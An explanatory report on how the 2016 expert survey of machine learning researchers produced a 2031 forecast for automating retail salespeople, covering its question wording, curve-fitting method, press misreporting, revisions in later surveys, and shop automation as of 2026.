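# The 2016 expert forecast that AI could work as a retail salesperson by 2031

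## What the 2016 survey asked, and how the answer became 2031

In the spring of 2016, a small group of researchers asked people in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, when machines would be able to do various human tasks and jobs, including that of retail salesperson. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by about 2031 machines could do that job better and more cheaply than people. The forecast is about what machines would be able to do, whether or not any shop used them.

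The survey was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which its organisers repeated in 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reported the main results and included the retail date in its abstract.

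The organisers wrote to the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey took about twelve minutes, and the organisers sent $250 to every tenth person as thanks. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely than others to reply.

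Grace and colleagues compared the people who answered the survey with 399 who had not. Those who answered were somewhat more junior (8.6 years since starting a doctorate, against 11.1) and had fewer citations. The researchers call the differences small, and in their data neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon a person expected human-level AI. For the retail question, the respondents' field is probably a bigger worry. Most worked in universities, and they specialized in machine learning, not robotics or retail. The paper partly addresses this by citing a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which roboticists and other AI experts gave dates for human-level AI (2065 and 2061) close to the paper's 2057. But the researchers grant that groups of experts might still differ on other topics, and roboticists might well differ on retail work because it includes carrying stock and tidying shelves.

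### The question

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the exact wording. A job counts as "fully automatable" once machines, with no human help, can do it better and at a lower cost than human workers. This definition excludes a machine that needs human supervision, or one that sells as well as a person but costs more to run.

Along with the definition, the organisers told respondents to ignore any part of a job where being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. They added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." The forecast would therefore come true if machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2031, even if shops kept hiring people.

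Respondents then considered four "present-day occupations" in this order: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Half of the respondents got what the organisers call the fixed-probabilities framing, which asked in how many years there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the job was fully automatable. The other half got the fixed-years framing, which asked how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person then named an occupation likely to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave dates or probabilities for that occupation and finally for "full automation of labor", when every occupation is fully automatable.

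The organisers asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who got the job questions were not told to assume this, so strictly speaking, their retail answers should allow for wars and collapses in funding as well as for the difficulty of the problem.

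The list also had no job descriptions. Respondents may have pictured a "retail salesperson" as someone who finds the right size in a clothes shop or persuades a couple to buy a better mattress in a showroom. Some may have pictured a cashier, which US government statistics treat as a separate occupation. Those respondents would reasonably have given an earlier date than those who pictured the mattress seller.

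The jury instruction raises a harder problem, because many shoppers like dealing with a human being. Being human could count as an intrinsic advantage, which respondents were to ignore, or as part of doing the job well. The jury example suggests the first reading, since a machine might weigh evidence perfectly and still not be acceptable as a juror simply because it is not a person. By analogy, a customer who wants a human just because they are human should not count against the machine. But selling consists largely of getting people to trust the seller and spend money. If shoppers buy less from a machine because they don't warm to it, it is hard to say that the machine does the job "better".

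It is perhaps sensible to count tact, persuasion and reading a customer's mood as skills, but to ignore the mere wish for human company. The questionnaire doesn't make that distinction, though, and it is hard to know how respondents made it, because only about a tenth of them saw a box for comments on how they had interpreted the questions.

In the same survey, the organisers also asked about 32 narrower tasks, which the paper calls milestones. They were more careful with these and described each one. For telephone banking, the system had to serve callers as well as human operators do "without annoying customers more than humans". The retail question included no such condition about shoppers.

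Retail is not among those 32 milestones, which had a different test. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, should it choose to. The system did not have to be cheaper than a worker. The milestone nearest to shop work was folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The combined forecast for it was 5.6 years, compared with about 15 for the whole job of retail salesperson. Grace (2017) pointed out in *Some survey results!* that we should expect a narrow task to arrive well before a similar-sounding occupation. She also warned that the dates in the abstract come from three different sets of questions, which respondents may not have approached in the same way.

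Little of this wording reached the published paper. Neither the journal version nor the preprint that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) had posted under the same title includes "Think feasibility, not adoption" or the jury example. A careful reader could still work out that the question was about feasibility, because the paper defines full automation by what machines "could be built" to do, and a note in the appendix explains that the job question asked when automation would become feasible. But the caption to the paper's main timeline describes every milestone as AI matching or surpassing human professionals, without mentioning cost, and refers readers to a table of full descriptions that has no entry for retail.

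Even the people who saw the instruction may not have followed it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 survey, prints the instruction in full. It suggests that some respondents may have taken the question about full automation of labor to require adoption anyway, as one possible reason why forecasts for "all occupations" are so much later than forecasts for "all tasks". If people misread the retail question in the same way, which is only a guess, their dates would be too late as forecasts of feasibility.

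### The answers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answer to each question, before any further calculation.

| Job | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50% / 75% / 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 / 13.5 / 20 | 30% / 60% / 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5% / 20% / 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0% / 1% / 10% |

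Respondents put retail second in line, a few years behind truck driving and far ahead of surgery. Either column by itself tells that story.

The two columns disagree, however. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent thought it would take 20 years to reach a 90% chance. In the fixed-years half, the median respondent put the chance within 20 years at only 60%. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so a difference of opinion between the two groups is an unlikely explanation. The form of the question made the difference. Nearly everywhere in the survey, people gave later forecasts when the organisers fixed the years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues note that the two forms are logically equivalent, that respondents did not treat them that way, and that earlier research does not clearly show which is more accurate, so they averaged over both.

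### From the answers to a date

The published date comes from a calculation with two main steps.

In the first, the authors turned each person's three answers into a continuous curve giving that person's probability for every future year. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curves start at zero in the year of the survey and climb towards 100%. Two numbers fix such a curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. For each respondent they chose the pair that came closest to the three answers by least squares. If the answers were probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, and F is the curve, that means making this sum as small as possible:

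(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly. An imaginary respondent who gave the median answers would put the chance at 10% in 5 years, 50% in 13.5 years and 90% in 20 years. Going from 10% to 50% takes 8.5 years, but going from 50% to 90% takes only 6.5. Gamma curves always take longer over the second stretch, so none can fit these answers exactly. The best fit gives about 3% at 5 years and 85% at 20 years, and reaches 50% at about 13 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, criticised the gamma curve for this but found, using the 2023 data, that curves matching every answer exactly hardly changed the combined result.

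The second step was to combine the curves. For each future year the authors took the probability from every respondent's curve and averaged them. With N respondents, the combined curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the date they report is the year in which it reaches 50%. This is the aggregate forecast. The paper calls such dates medians, which invites confusion with the median answers in the table above; in this case the word refers to the halfway point of the averaged curve. Grace herself called the survey's aggregate "basically a mean".

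An average of this kind can produce a date that nobody believes in. If one respondent gives a 90% chance that machines will be able to do the job by 2031 and another gives 10%, their average is 50%, though neither of them thinks the chances are even. So researchers did not agree on 2031, and possibly none of them wrote it down.

The median answers allow a rough check on the result, although this is not the paper's method. In the fixed-years half, the median chance rises from 30% at 10 years to 60% at 20 years. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 16.7 years. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answer for a 50% chance was 13.5 years. The average of the two is 15.1 years, and 15 years from 2016 is 2031.

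Averaging the probabilities instead of the years is closer to the paper's method. With straight lines drawn through both sets of medians, the combined probability reaches 50% at about 14.5 years, around the end of 2030. Either way, the published date looks like a fair summary of the responses, not an artifact of the curve-fitting.

(The paper's appendix gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50. The questionnaire and the results page both have 10, 20 and 50, and the check uses those. With 25 in place of 20, the first version would have come out at about 2033.)

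The 2031 date depends on averaging the two framings. By the same arithmetic, it would probably have been 2029 or 2030 if the organisers had asked everyone the question in the fixed-probabilities form, as earlier surveys of this type had done. If they had used only fixed years, it would have been nearer 2033.

For retail that gap is modest, but the framings differ more at higher probabilities. In the paper's timeline, each date has a bar running from the year when the combined probability reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. The bars show how unsure the respondents were, not sampling error. Straight lines through the retail medians suggest that both framings reach 25% after roughly 8 years, in 2024. They reach 75% after about 18 years (2034) in the fixed-probabilities answers and about 34 years (2050) in the fixed-years answers. Respondents agreed fairly well on when the job might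 first become automatable, but their estimates of how long it could take if things went slowly depended heavily on how the organisers put the question.

### How many people the date rests on

The survey had 352 respondents in total, but to keep it short, the organisers gave each person only some of the questions. Most people were asked directly about HLMI instead of about jobs. The table of past results in the 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues lists 259 responses to the 2016 HLMI question and 97 to the question on full automation of labor, which came at the end of the job questions. These counts include unusable answers that were later removed. The retail date is therefore based on answers from fewer than a hundred people, about fifty for each framing.

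Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree and calculated a separate retail forecast for each of three regions. The combined curve reached 50% after 10.0 years for those who had studied in Asia, 18.8 years for Europe and 20.2 years for North America. That puts the dates at 2026 for Asia, about 2035 for Europe and about 2036 for North America. The headline date of 2031 falls between the Asian forecast and the other two.

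Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates than the others for some jobs but not all. They and the North Americans nearly agreed on truck driving, at 10.2 and 10.6 years, and the Europeans gave the earliest date for AI researchers. For retail, the North American figure is twice the Asian one. People from different regions may have had different kinds of shops in mind, since the question gave only a job title, or the difference may equally be noise. If the people who got the job questions were spread across regions like the whole sample, each regional figure comes from 25 to 30 respondents. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

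## How the press reported the forecast

Few people who read about the 2031 date in 2017 are likely to have seen the questionnaire. Most reporters seem to have worked from the paper's abstract, because many articles give the same six examples, usually in the same order: translation, high-school essays, truck driving, retail, a bestselling book and surgery.

In that abstract, Grace and colleagues wrote that AI would outperform humans "in many activities in the next ten years" and gave those six as examples, including "working in retail (by 2031)". But 2031 was 15 years after the survey, and the dates for the bestseller (2049) and surgery (2053) were later still. The ten-year claim fits the survey's narrower milestones, since respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within a decade, but retail was not among them. The journal version of July 2018 has the same slip.

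More importantly, the abstract shortened the question. "Outperform humans" omits the condition that the machine must be cheaper. The abstract gives the 50% chance only in the next sentence, which is about all tasks and all jobs, so the retail date looks like a definite prediction. "Working in retail" is also broader than "retail salesperson" and could include cashiers, shelf stackers and store managers, jobs the organisers had not asked about.

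### What reporters kept and what they lost

The Independent changed "the next ten years" to "the near future" but kept all six examples under that phrase. On the technology site Hacker Noon, azeem (2017) put the mistaken ten-year span in the headline, *Will AI outperform humans in the next 10 years?* Axios' *A timeline of when AI could outperform humans* (2017), Tung's *AI experts predict the future* (2017) for ZDNet, and a report in The Community Voice, a Kansas newspaper, gave the dates without an overall span. The Community Voice report appears to be Newsweek's text.

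Several outlets corrected this error. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) places only translation, essays and trucks within the decade and reports that retail "will take longer". Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017) divides the tasks the same way. Its opening is nearly identical to MIT Technology Review's *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance* (2017), so the correction probably began with MIT Technology Review. The correction slightly overstated the gap by grouping retail with surgery among the tasks that would take "much longer", although the date for retail was only four years after the one for trucks.

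None of these reports, corrected or not, gave a 50% chance for the retail forecast. Like the abstract, they gave that figure only for the forecast about all tasks. Six of them compare as follows on the other points.

| Report | Cheaper as well as better? | Ability or job losses? | Disagreement among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics Law Journal | Yes, for every task in the survey | Ability | By region; none by age or citations |
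| Axios | Yes, but only for "every task" | Ability, with unemployment as a possible risk | By region |
| The Independent | Yes, but only for "all tasks" | Ability | By region |
| World Economic Forum | No | Ability in the text, job losses in the headline | By region |
| Tung | Only in a passage on an "intelligence explosion" | Ability for retail, job losses for truck drivers | Not mentioned |
| The Community Voice | No | Ability, followed by mass unemployment | Not mentioned |

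The Robotics Law Journal's version is the most accurate of the six. The Community Voice's article has the best wording on feasibility, because it gives the dates by which AI "will be able to" do each task, but it then discusses self-driving cars, unprecedented unemployment and a universal basic income.

When the coverage was wrong about jobs, the error was often in the headline. Tung's full headline said truck drivers would be "out of jobs by 2027", while the article said only that they "could be made redundant". Business Insider's report, by Chris Weller and Skye Gould, made the same error in its first line, which told readers not to expect a human at the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027. Weller and Gould described the forecast's dates as the years in which AI was "slated to take over".

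The World Economic Forum republished that article as *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), and the Greek news site Protothema reprinted it under the same title in March 2018. The article gives no date for retail. It gives 2051 as the year for all human tasks, which is ten years too early, since 45 years from 2016 is 2061. The Greek reprint repeated the mistake.

Some smaller outlets reported the retail forecast as a prediction of what shops would install. Big Think's *Here’s when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus* told readers to expect "A.I.-driven machines in retail by 2031", and Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* said machines would be serving customers in shops by then. AI Business wrote that machines would "sell more product", which a shop could measure but is only part of the job. RTInsights'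 *When Machines Overtake Us* came closest to the survey question with "an AI retail salesperson".

The forecast gave even odds that AI would be able to do the job by 2031, but job losses could come earlier or later. According to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, an annotated list of 23 reports, the South African site 2OceansVibe pointed out that people might keep some jobs even though machines could do them. Consumerist's *A Computer Will Be Better Than You At Your Job Soon* (2017) argued that workers should worry about the day their bosses decide that a machine is "good enough", as many bosses had already decided about chatbots that were worse than people but much cheaper. By that reasoning, a shop could replace its sales staff years before any machine passes the survey's test.

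Press reports left out most of the survey question, so writers could use the same date to support opposite advice. In *Machines Will Take Your Job in _____ Years*, published on the lifestyle site InsideHook, Miller (2017) warned that retail salespeople "should be worried". Another InsideHook article grouped retail workers with writers and doctors, who "can rest easy—for a little while". Both writers were working from a date of about 2031, but Miller was comparing retail with AI research, whose automation the survey put most of a century away, and the other writer was comparing it with truck driving.

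### How sure the experts sounded

Four of the six reports in the table mentioned that respondents from Asia expected machines to do all tasks far sooner than those from North America did (30 years against 74). None mentioned the similar split in the retail forecasts (10 years against 20), which appeared in the paper's appendix but not in its abstract.

The Independent also confused a probability with a share of people. It reported that 10% of the experts believed machines would do every task better and more cheaply within nine years, but the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this. The same mistake would turn the retail forecast into a claim that half of the experts expected AI to work as a retail salesperson by 2031 and half did not. Axios made a different mistake, writing that once AI could do every task it would "rapidly become superior to humans". The median respondent gave a 10%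 chance of that happening within two years.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander paid more attention to the disagreement among the experts. In a review on the blog Slate Star Codex, he wrote that they thought "a lot of different things." Consumerist also explained that the bars on the paper's chart showed ranges, such as two to 14 years for folding laundry.

Several writers used the board game Go to check the experts' judgment. The respondents had apparently expected AI to beat the best human players in about 2027 or 2028, but DeepMind's AlphaGo program had already done it. The Robotics Law Journal's version reads, "That took two years rather than 12." If the experts were wrong by ten years about Go, a reader might well expect AI to be capable of shop work earlier than forecast too.

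AlphaGo's win over the champion Lee Sedol doesn't show that the survey's Go forecast was wrong. The match took place in March 2016 and the survey opened in May, so the respondents were not failing to foresee it. Consumerist and the Robotics Law Journal both dated the survey to 2015, which made it look as though they had. The question was also about a program that had played only as many games as its human opponent. Tung explained this and quoted the researchers' estimate that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 for Lee.

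MIT Technology Review's article, at least in the Robotics Law Journal's version, also questioned forecasts of 45 years on the grounds that a working life lasts about 40, so no current expert has practical experience with the technology concerned. AI Impacts replied that it had found no evidence for this theory. The objection hardly applies to the retail forecast, which looked only 15 years ahead. Katja Grace's own caution is broader. The notes to her interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast list the retail date with those for truck driving, writing bestsellers and surgery, and report that she regards such guesses as only weak evidence.

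### One item in a list

Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, counted 137 news stories about the paper and ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, but very little of this attention went to retail. The *Media* page on Grace's website lists 27 pieces that discussed or cited the 2016 survey. Two of their headlines name occupations. Tung's mentions truck drivers and surgeons, and one from the language-industry site Slator is about the end of the human translator. AI Impacts' notes on its 23 reports mention Go, translation and clothes-folding robots, but not retail sales. Miller's short article gave the job more prominence than most, but mentioned it in the same sentence as translators.

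Headlines may have left out retail because readers had already heard a similar prediction. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, and they put the probability for retail salespersons at 92%. Newspapers cited the study for years. Darrow's *Will a Robot Replace You at Work?* (2017), published in Fortune the same week as much of the coverage of Grace's survey, told readers about a website where they could look up the risk to their own job.

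The 92% came from a very different method. As American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* explains, machine learning researchers first classified a set of occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to relate those labels to the traits of each job, such as how much originality or manual skill it needs, and to work out a probability for the rest. The Next Web's *What are the odds of losing your job to automation* counted nine traits, one of them being whether the worker has to help others personally. (One might have expected that trait to protect a shop assistant more than it did.)

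The 92% measures how much a retail salesperson's job resembles jobs that experts had already judged automatable. Nobody estimated the year when the job could be automated, and the study gave only a loose timescale of a decade or two for all high-risk occupations. Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated dates or probabilities themselves, without a list of traits to score.

If Frey and Osborne's 92% means the chance within 20 years, it almost matches the median answer in the fixed-probabilities half of Grace's survey, a 90% chance in 20 years, but is far above the 60% from the fixed-years half. The match is weak support for either figure, because Frey and Osborne estimated technical capability and did not require the machine to cost less than the worker.

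Even before the survey, retail jobs combined a high risk score with healthy demand for staff. Peterson (2015), in *The 12 jobs most at risk of being replaced by robots*, reported that retail openings on the job site Indeed had risen 26% in a year, while jobseekers' interest in them had fallen.

### Later coverage

The press had largely stopped writing about occupations by the time the survey's later rounds came out. Of the nine headlines Grace lists for the 2023 survey, six are about the risk of human extinction and none mentions a specific job.

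Retail did get into a headline in November 2023, when the market research firm HolonIQ charted results from the 2022 survey in *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023). HolonIQ's heading described retail sales staff and truck drivers as at risk of full automation within half a century. The survey had asked for the chance that machines could do all of the work in a job, but HolonIQ's notes gave truck driving "an estimated 90% automation" over that period and retail sales 80%, as if these were the shares of the work that machines would take over.

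## How the 2022 and 2023 surveys revised the date

AI Impacts asked researchers the same retail question again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Both times the combined date was later than 2031, although the 2023 date was earlier than the 2022 one. The organisers printed exact dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor, but showed the retail date only as a point on their charts.

### The two repeats

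In 2022 the organisers again surveyed researchers from the two conferences they had used in 2016, NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either conference the year before, and received 738 responses (17%) between 12 June and 3 August. About a quarter of the respondents did not finish the survey. Anyone who had taken part in 2016 got their old questions again, so that AI Impacts could compare their answers over time.

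For 2023 the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they first offered a $50 reward to one group and not to another, then extended it to everyone because it raised the response rate. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so the 2023 respondents had had access for most of a year to a chatbot that could hold a conversation about nearly any product.

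The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same definition, four occupations and two framings for the job question as in 2016. The last of the job questions, on full automation of labor, received 202 usable answers in 2022 and 774 in 2023. The 2023 retail date is therefore based on several times as many answers as the 2016 date.

The wider pool could have changed the result by itself. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences with those from the new venues. The two groups' retail dates differed by 0.03 years, or about eleven days.

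Baobao Zhang and colleagues also surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, but they reworded many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own, so the 2019 survey can't reliably show how forecasts changed between 2016 and 2022.

### The retail date in three surveys

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
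| Answers to the last job question | 97, before cleaning | 202 | 774 |
| Combined date for a 50% chance | 2031 | Later than in 2023, but before 2040 | After 2031, and by about 2035 |
| Years from the survey to that date | 15 | Between 9 and 18 | Between 8 and 12 |
| Median chance within 20 years | 60% (by 2036) | On a chart only | 50% (by 2043) |
| Median chance within 50 years | 91.5% (by 2066) | 80% (by 2072) | 90% (by 2073) |

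The ranges for 2022 and 2023 are inferences from the charts. In the October 2025 journal version of their report, Grace and colleagues write that respondents in both repeat surveys expected retail sales to become automatable later than respondents had in 2016. In their chart of the 2023 milestones, ordered by date, retail comes just before working out the physical laws of a virtual world, which had a combined forecast of 12 years, or 2035. The 2022 date for retail was later than the 2023 date but still before 2040, since it fits on a chart whose scale ends before that year.

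The forecast date became later by at most four years between 2016 and 2023. Because seven years passed in that time, the expected wait for a machine that could do the job became shorter, though by less than seven years.

The date implied by the fixed-years answers moved about ten years later. In 2016, a straight line through the medians reached 50% in about 2033. In 2023, Adamczewski reports, the median respondent in the half of the sample given this framing put the chance at 50% by 2043. The combined date moved much less, so respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing must have kept their dates about the same or moved them earlier.

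The 80% figure for 2022 comes from a HolonIQ chart based on the survey's results and is presumably a median like the others. If so, the 2022 respondents were the most doubtful of the three groups about retail in the long run, which fits with their combined date being the latest.

A slip of this size could be due to sampling alone. The 2016 date comes from the answers of fewer than a hundred people, and the regional forecasts in that survey ranged from 10 to 20 years. A second sample of the same size could easily have produced 2029 or 2033.

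Researchers also gave later dates in the repeat surveys for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016. But the combined date for HLMI, meaning machines that can do everything, moved earlier over the same period, from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047. Perhaps the near dates given in 2016 were too early and researchers corrected them over time, while progress in language models changed their view of the longer run.

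The forecast for truck driving moved back much more than the one for retail. In 2016 it was 2027, the earliest of the four jobs. The 2023 chart places truck driving between two tasks forecast to take about 12 years, which suggests a date of around 2035, later than retail.

### How sure is the change from 2022 to 2023?

Grace and colleagues tested the change for people who got the fixed-probabilities framing, using each person's answer for a 50% chance. They used Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after dropping the highest and lowest answers in each. Ordinary averages would have been useless because some people wrote "never", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years in the 2023 data.

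The average answer for retail fell by 3.48 years (95% interval 1.01 to 5.94 years, p = 0.006), while the average for truck driving did not change significantly (p = 0.908).

The table of results gives no unit, but the organisers stored each answer as a number of years from the survey, subtracting 2022 or 2023 when someone typed a calendar year. The 3.48 is therefore almost certainly the number of years by which the expected wait shortened. Some reduction was to be expected because the surveys were about fourteen months apart, so anyone who kept to the same calendar date would have given a shorter wait in the second survey.

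After those months are subtracted, the calendar date is about 2.3 years earlier, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 4.8 years, which just includes zero. The test therefore gives good evidence that respondents thought the event was fewer years away, but weaker evidence that they had changed their minds about when it would happen. The wait for truck driving did not change, so its date moved later by a little over a year in this half of the sample.

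The researchers tested 39 questions in this way, including the retail one. With that many tests, about two would give p-values below 0.05 by luck alone. Thirteen did, so luck can't explain the general shift, but it could still have exaggerated any single result. On the chart of changes in the combined dates, retail has the third-largest change among the nearer milestones, after writing a bestselling novel and translating a newly discovered language. All three mainly involve working with words, at least if respondents pictured the salesperson talking to customers.

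### What the raw answers look like

Adamczewski used the retail question as his example when he reanalysed the 2023 data. He went back to the respondents' original answers, before any curve fitting.

Respondents disagreed widely. For 2043, the middle half put the chance that machines could do the job between 30% and 90%, and the middle 70% put it between 10% and 98%. For 2073, more than a quarter said that machines would certainly be able to do it.

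The answers depended as much on how the question was worded as on who answered it. Among respondents given fixed years, the median chance for 2043 was 50%. Among those given fixed probabilities, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner. For 2073, the median chance in the fixed-years group was 90%, while at least 85% of the other group expected to reach 90% before then. In 2016 the two framings had been about three years apart at the 50% mark. The gap was probably wider by 2023, because the combined curve reached 50% by about 2035, while the fixed-years median reached it only in 2043.

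By comparison, the choice of curve hardly matters. Adamczewski criticizes the published method because the gamma curve can fail to pass through all three answers, and because least squares then tends to match two of them closely and miss the third by a wide margin. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. That is a difference of ten percentage points, but it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

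He prefers to choose the curve F that makes the log loss as small as possible:

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

Here pᵢ is the probability that the person gave for time tᵢ. This measure penalises a miss near 0% or 100% much more heavily than a miss of the same size near 50%. Adamczewski judged that least squares had fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. Switching to the log loss still made little difference to the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

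The averaging method matters more. The organisers take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and Adamczewski also tried the median. Suppose three people give chances of 2%, 10% and 60% for an early year. The mean is 24% and the median is 10%. If they give 40%, 90% and 98% for a much later year, the mean is 76% and the median is 90%. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher, so it makes the group look more certain about the timing. Adamczewski found this pattern for retail and for every other job he plotted.

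The 50% date lies between those two ends, where the curves have to cross, and it can move less than the 20% or 80% dates. His preferred method and the published one gave very similar 50% years for HLMI and full automation of labor. He gives no figures for retail.

He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. But an answer of 100% has infinite odds, so even one would make the combined forecast 100%, and the retail data contain many such answers.

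His firmer advice is to show how far respondents disagree and to give two points on the curve, such as the years for 20% and 80%, instead of a single date. That seems right for retail, because "by 2031" suggests more precision than the answers had, and the difference between 2031 and 2033 or 2035 is much smaller than the difference between the two framings.

### Why jobs came out so much later than tasks

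The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. It is just as clear in the raw answers to the 2023 survey, where the median chance within 20 years was 30% for machines that can do every task and 2% for machines that can do every job.

This makes little sense if a job is a set of tasks, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The 2023 dates for surgeon and AI researcher were also later than the date for HLMI, so respondents as a group expected machines to be able to do every task before they could do these two jobs.

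In their preprint, Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- Only the people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The job questions took people through particular occupations first, which may have made full automation seem harder.
- Some people may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work.
- Some may have answered about adoption, although the question told them not to.

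The researchers write in both the preprint and the journal version that they do not know what explains the gap. The last two suggestions came from their experience testing the questions. The journal version keeps only the first two suggestions.

These reasons apply to retail in different ways. Respondents were asked about retail third, after truck drivers and surgeons but before they were asked to name one of the last jobs that machines would master. If they had physical work in mind, they would rightly give a later date for retail, since a salesperson fetches shoes and folds jumpers. If they misread the question as asking when AI would be adopted, their date would be too late as a forecast of when AI could do the job.

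Nobody can say how much the job questions lengthened the retail forecast. In the 2023 survey, the predicted wait for full automation of labor was nearly four times the wait for HLMI (93 years against 24). If the job questions had stretched every answer by that factor, correcting for it would cut the retail forecast from 8 to 12 years to two or three, and it is hard to believe that researchers in 2023 expected automation that soon. The distortion is probably much greater for distant and open-ended events than for a familiar job. Sales was also not among the five most common categories when respondents named occupations likely to be among the last to be automatable. Those were computing and mathematics, science, healthcare, management, and the arts and media.

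The retail date also avoids the most obvious contradiction, because it comes before the HLMI date. A person can consistently expect machines to work as retail salespeople in 2034 and to do everything else by 2047.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts has since run the survey a fourth time, in 2024, and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which has the phrase "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle. An earlier date for advanced AI in general does not necessarily mean an earlier date for retail. Between 2016 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier, but the retail date moved later.

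## What AI and robots can do in shops in 2026

The survey questions about retail salespersons didn't describe the job. O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists 24 tasks for retail salespersons, a category that includes people who sell clothes, furniture, appliances and cars. The tasks fall roughly into six groups.

| Part of the job | Examples | Talk and records, or physical work? |
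|---|---|---|
| Finding out what shoppers want | Greeting them, asking what they need | Talk |
| Advising and selling | Recommending and describing goods, quoting trade-in values, arranging finance or delivery | Mostly talk |
| Fetching and demonstrating | Finding goods, showing how they work, helping people try them on | Physical |
| Taking payment | Working out totals, handling cash and cards, bagging, accepting returns | Both |
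| Looking after stock | Arranging displays, counting and reordering goods, cleaning shelves | Mostly physical |
| Preventing theft | Spotting risks and knowing how to handle them | Both |

The forecast comes true if machines can do all of this without human help, better than people and at a lower total cost, even if few shops use them. The machines do not have to work the way a person does. For example, a shop that stopped taking cash would not need a robot to count coins.

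Online shops are harder to classify, since they sell goods without a salesperson. But they were already common in 2016, when respondents predicted that the job would be automated in about 15 years, so respondents almost certainly did not think that sending customers to a website was enough.

To compete on cost, a machine has to undercut low wages. The median wage for retail salespeople was $17.03 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET. In clothing, shoe and jewelry shops it was $15.53 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Retail Sales Workers*. Employers also pay taxes and benefits, but a machine needs repairs, software and installation. Clothes shops may be the hardest place to meet the test, because wages are low and much of the work is handling soft goods.

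### Self-checkout and cashierless shops

Self-checkouts, the most familiar machines in shops, are weak evidence for this forecast. In US statistics, cashiers are a separate occupation from salespersons, and their work is processing payments. Salespersons also take payments, but this is a small part of their listed tasks. Self-checkouts also leave much of the cashier's work to customers, who scan and bag the goods.

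Cashierless shops automate more of the process. In Amazon's Go stores, cameras and sensors recorded what people picked up, and the system charged them after they left. Amazon reportedly decided in January 2026 to close the stores. If the technology cost more than cashiers, that would matter for automating payment. But the stores mostly sold things like sandwiches and drinks, which few customers need advice to buy, so their success or failure is little evidence of whether AI could sell a sofa.

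### Advice and selling

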